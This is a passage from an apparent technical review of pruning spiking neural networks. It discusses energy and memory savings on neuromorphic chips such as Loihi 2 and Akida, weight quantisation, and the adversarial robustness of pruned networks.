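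The gain is smaller than expected from the sparsity. Uniform pruning to 90 per cent, with 15 per cent more spikes, gave a gain of 6.1 times. The gain would have been 8.7 times if spikes had stayed spread over the connections as before, so they must have become more common where many connections survive. The gap is much wider with non-uniform pruning, where 100 times fewer weights give a gain of only 8.6 times. Schmolli and colleagues found higher spike rates in the layers that kept more connections. Convolution probably widens the gap further, because each weight in an early layer applies at many more image positions than a weight in a late one.

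At 90 per cent sparsity, the uniform network is by this estimate nearly three times as efficient as the non-uniform one. It is also slightly more robust at ε = 8/255. Going to 99 per cent sparsity with the non-uniform rule cuts energy by another 29 per cent and removes nine tenths of the remaining weights, but lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and robust accuracy by 3.2 points.

### Savings on a real chip

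The formula counts only additions, but real chips also use energy for other work. Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, profiled the neuromorphic chips Akida AKD1000, Speck and Loihi 2. They found that current chips can exploit weight sparsity only to a limited extent in convolutional networks, the only kind used in the robustness study. They suggest that pruning methods for such networks may need changes to the hardware.

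Their model of a fully connected layer explains part of the difficulty. Suppose N neurons feed another N, a share m of the inputs is active at a time step, and a share w of the connections survives pruning. The chip then performs about m·w·N² weight fetches and additions, N neuron updates and m·N message transfers. Pruning reduces only the weight fetches and additions.

With N = 1,000 and m = 0.125, a dense layer needs 125,000 additions, 1,000 updates and 125 messages. Pruning 99 per cent of the weights reduces the additions to 1,250 and leaves the other two counts unchanged. If all three operations count equally, the total falls by a factor of 53. If an update counts as ten additions, it falls by a factor of 12. Counting only additions would give a factor of 100.

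Uneven sparsity also limits how much pruning speeds up the chip, because the cores work in parallel and all wait for the slowest at the end of each time step. If pruning leaves most cores with 1 per cent of their connections but one core with 30 per cent, the others still have to wait for that core. Non-uniform pruning, which protects accuracy best at 99 per cent sparsity, may cause this imbalance unless the designer spreads the denser layers over more cores.

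Unstructured sparsity can still work well on some hardware. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) describes Loihi 2 as able to process unstructured sparse weight matrices efficiently. Its networks are linear and recurrent, however, so the result may not carry over to convolutional SNNs. Yik and colleagues improved energy use by up to 4.36 times at equal accuracy by training for sparsity. Sparse signals between neurons reduce both additions and messages, but the robust SNNs sent slightly more spikes after pruning.

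Memory savings also shrink when the chip has to store the position of each surviving weight. If each position takes 16 bits, 99 per cent sparsity reduces storage by a factor of 67 rather than 100 for 32-bit weights, and by a factor of only 20 for 4-bit weights.

### Ordinary pruning, rounding and event data

Schmolli and colleagues did not quantise their weights, so a designer would have to round them before using a low-precision chip such as Akida. If the surviving weights are mostly large, rounding would change them by only a small proportion and could do less harm than in a dense network. But where a neuron has only about six inputs, rounding could do more harm, because one badly rounded weight can determine whether the neuron spikes.

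Each input was a photograph repeated at every time step. The method needs an ANN trained on the same task, which is easy to obtain for photographs but harder for event-camera recordings. An attacker who can shift or insert events may also exploit timing, which these networks never had to use.

The main limitation for judging the effect of compression is that even the magnitude-pruned networks started from a robust ANN and went through adversarial training both before and after conversion. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a designer takes an ordinary SNN, deletes its smallest weights and retrains it on clean images. Ahmad and colleagues found that their digit networks lost robustness when they deleted small weights without retraining, but those results are inconsistent and so are only weak evidence for this case.

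No later study appears to have repeated the attacks on pruned SNNs, with or without quantised weights. Sun and colleagues found that most rounding methods flip similar numbers of spikes at 4 bits and reach similar accuracy, but they counted the flips on unattacked images, so their results cannot show whether the flips make an attack easier.

Testing whether ordinary pruning reduces robustness would require a perturbation limit smaller than ε = 8/255. At that limit, the ordinary SNN that Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked with PGD already had zero accuracy, so pruning could not lower it further.
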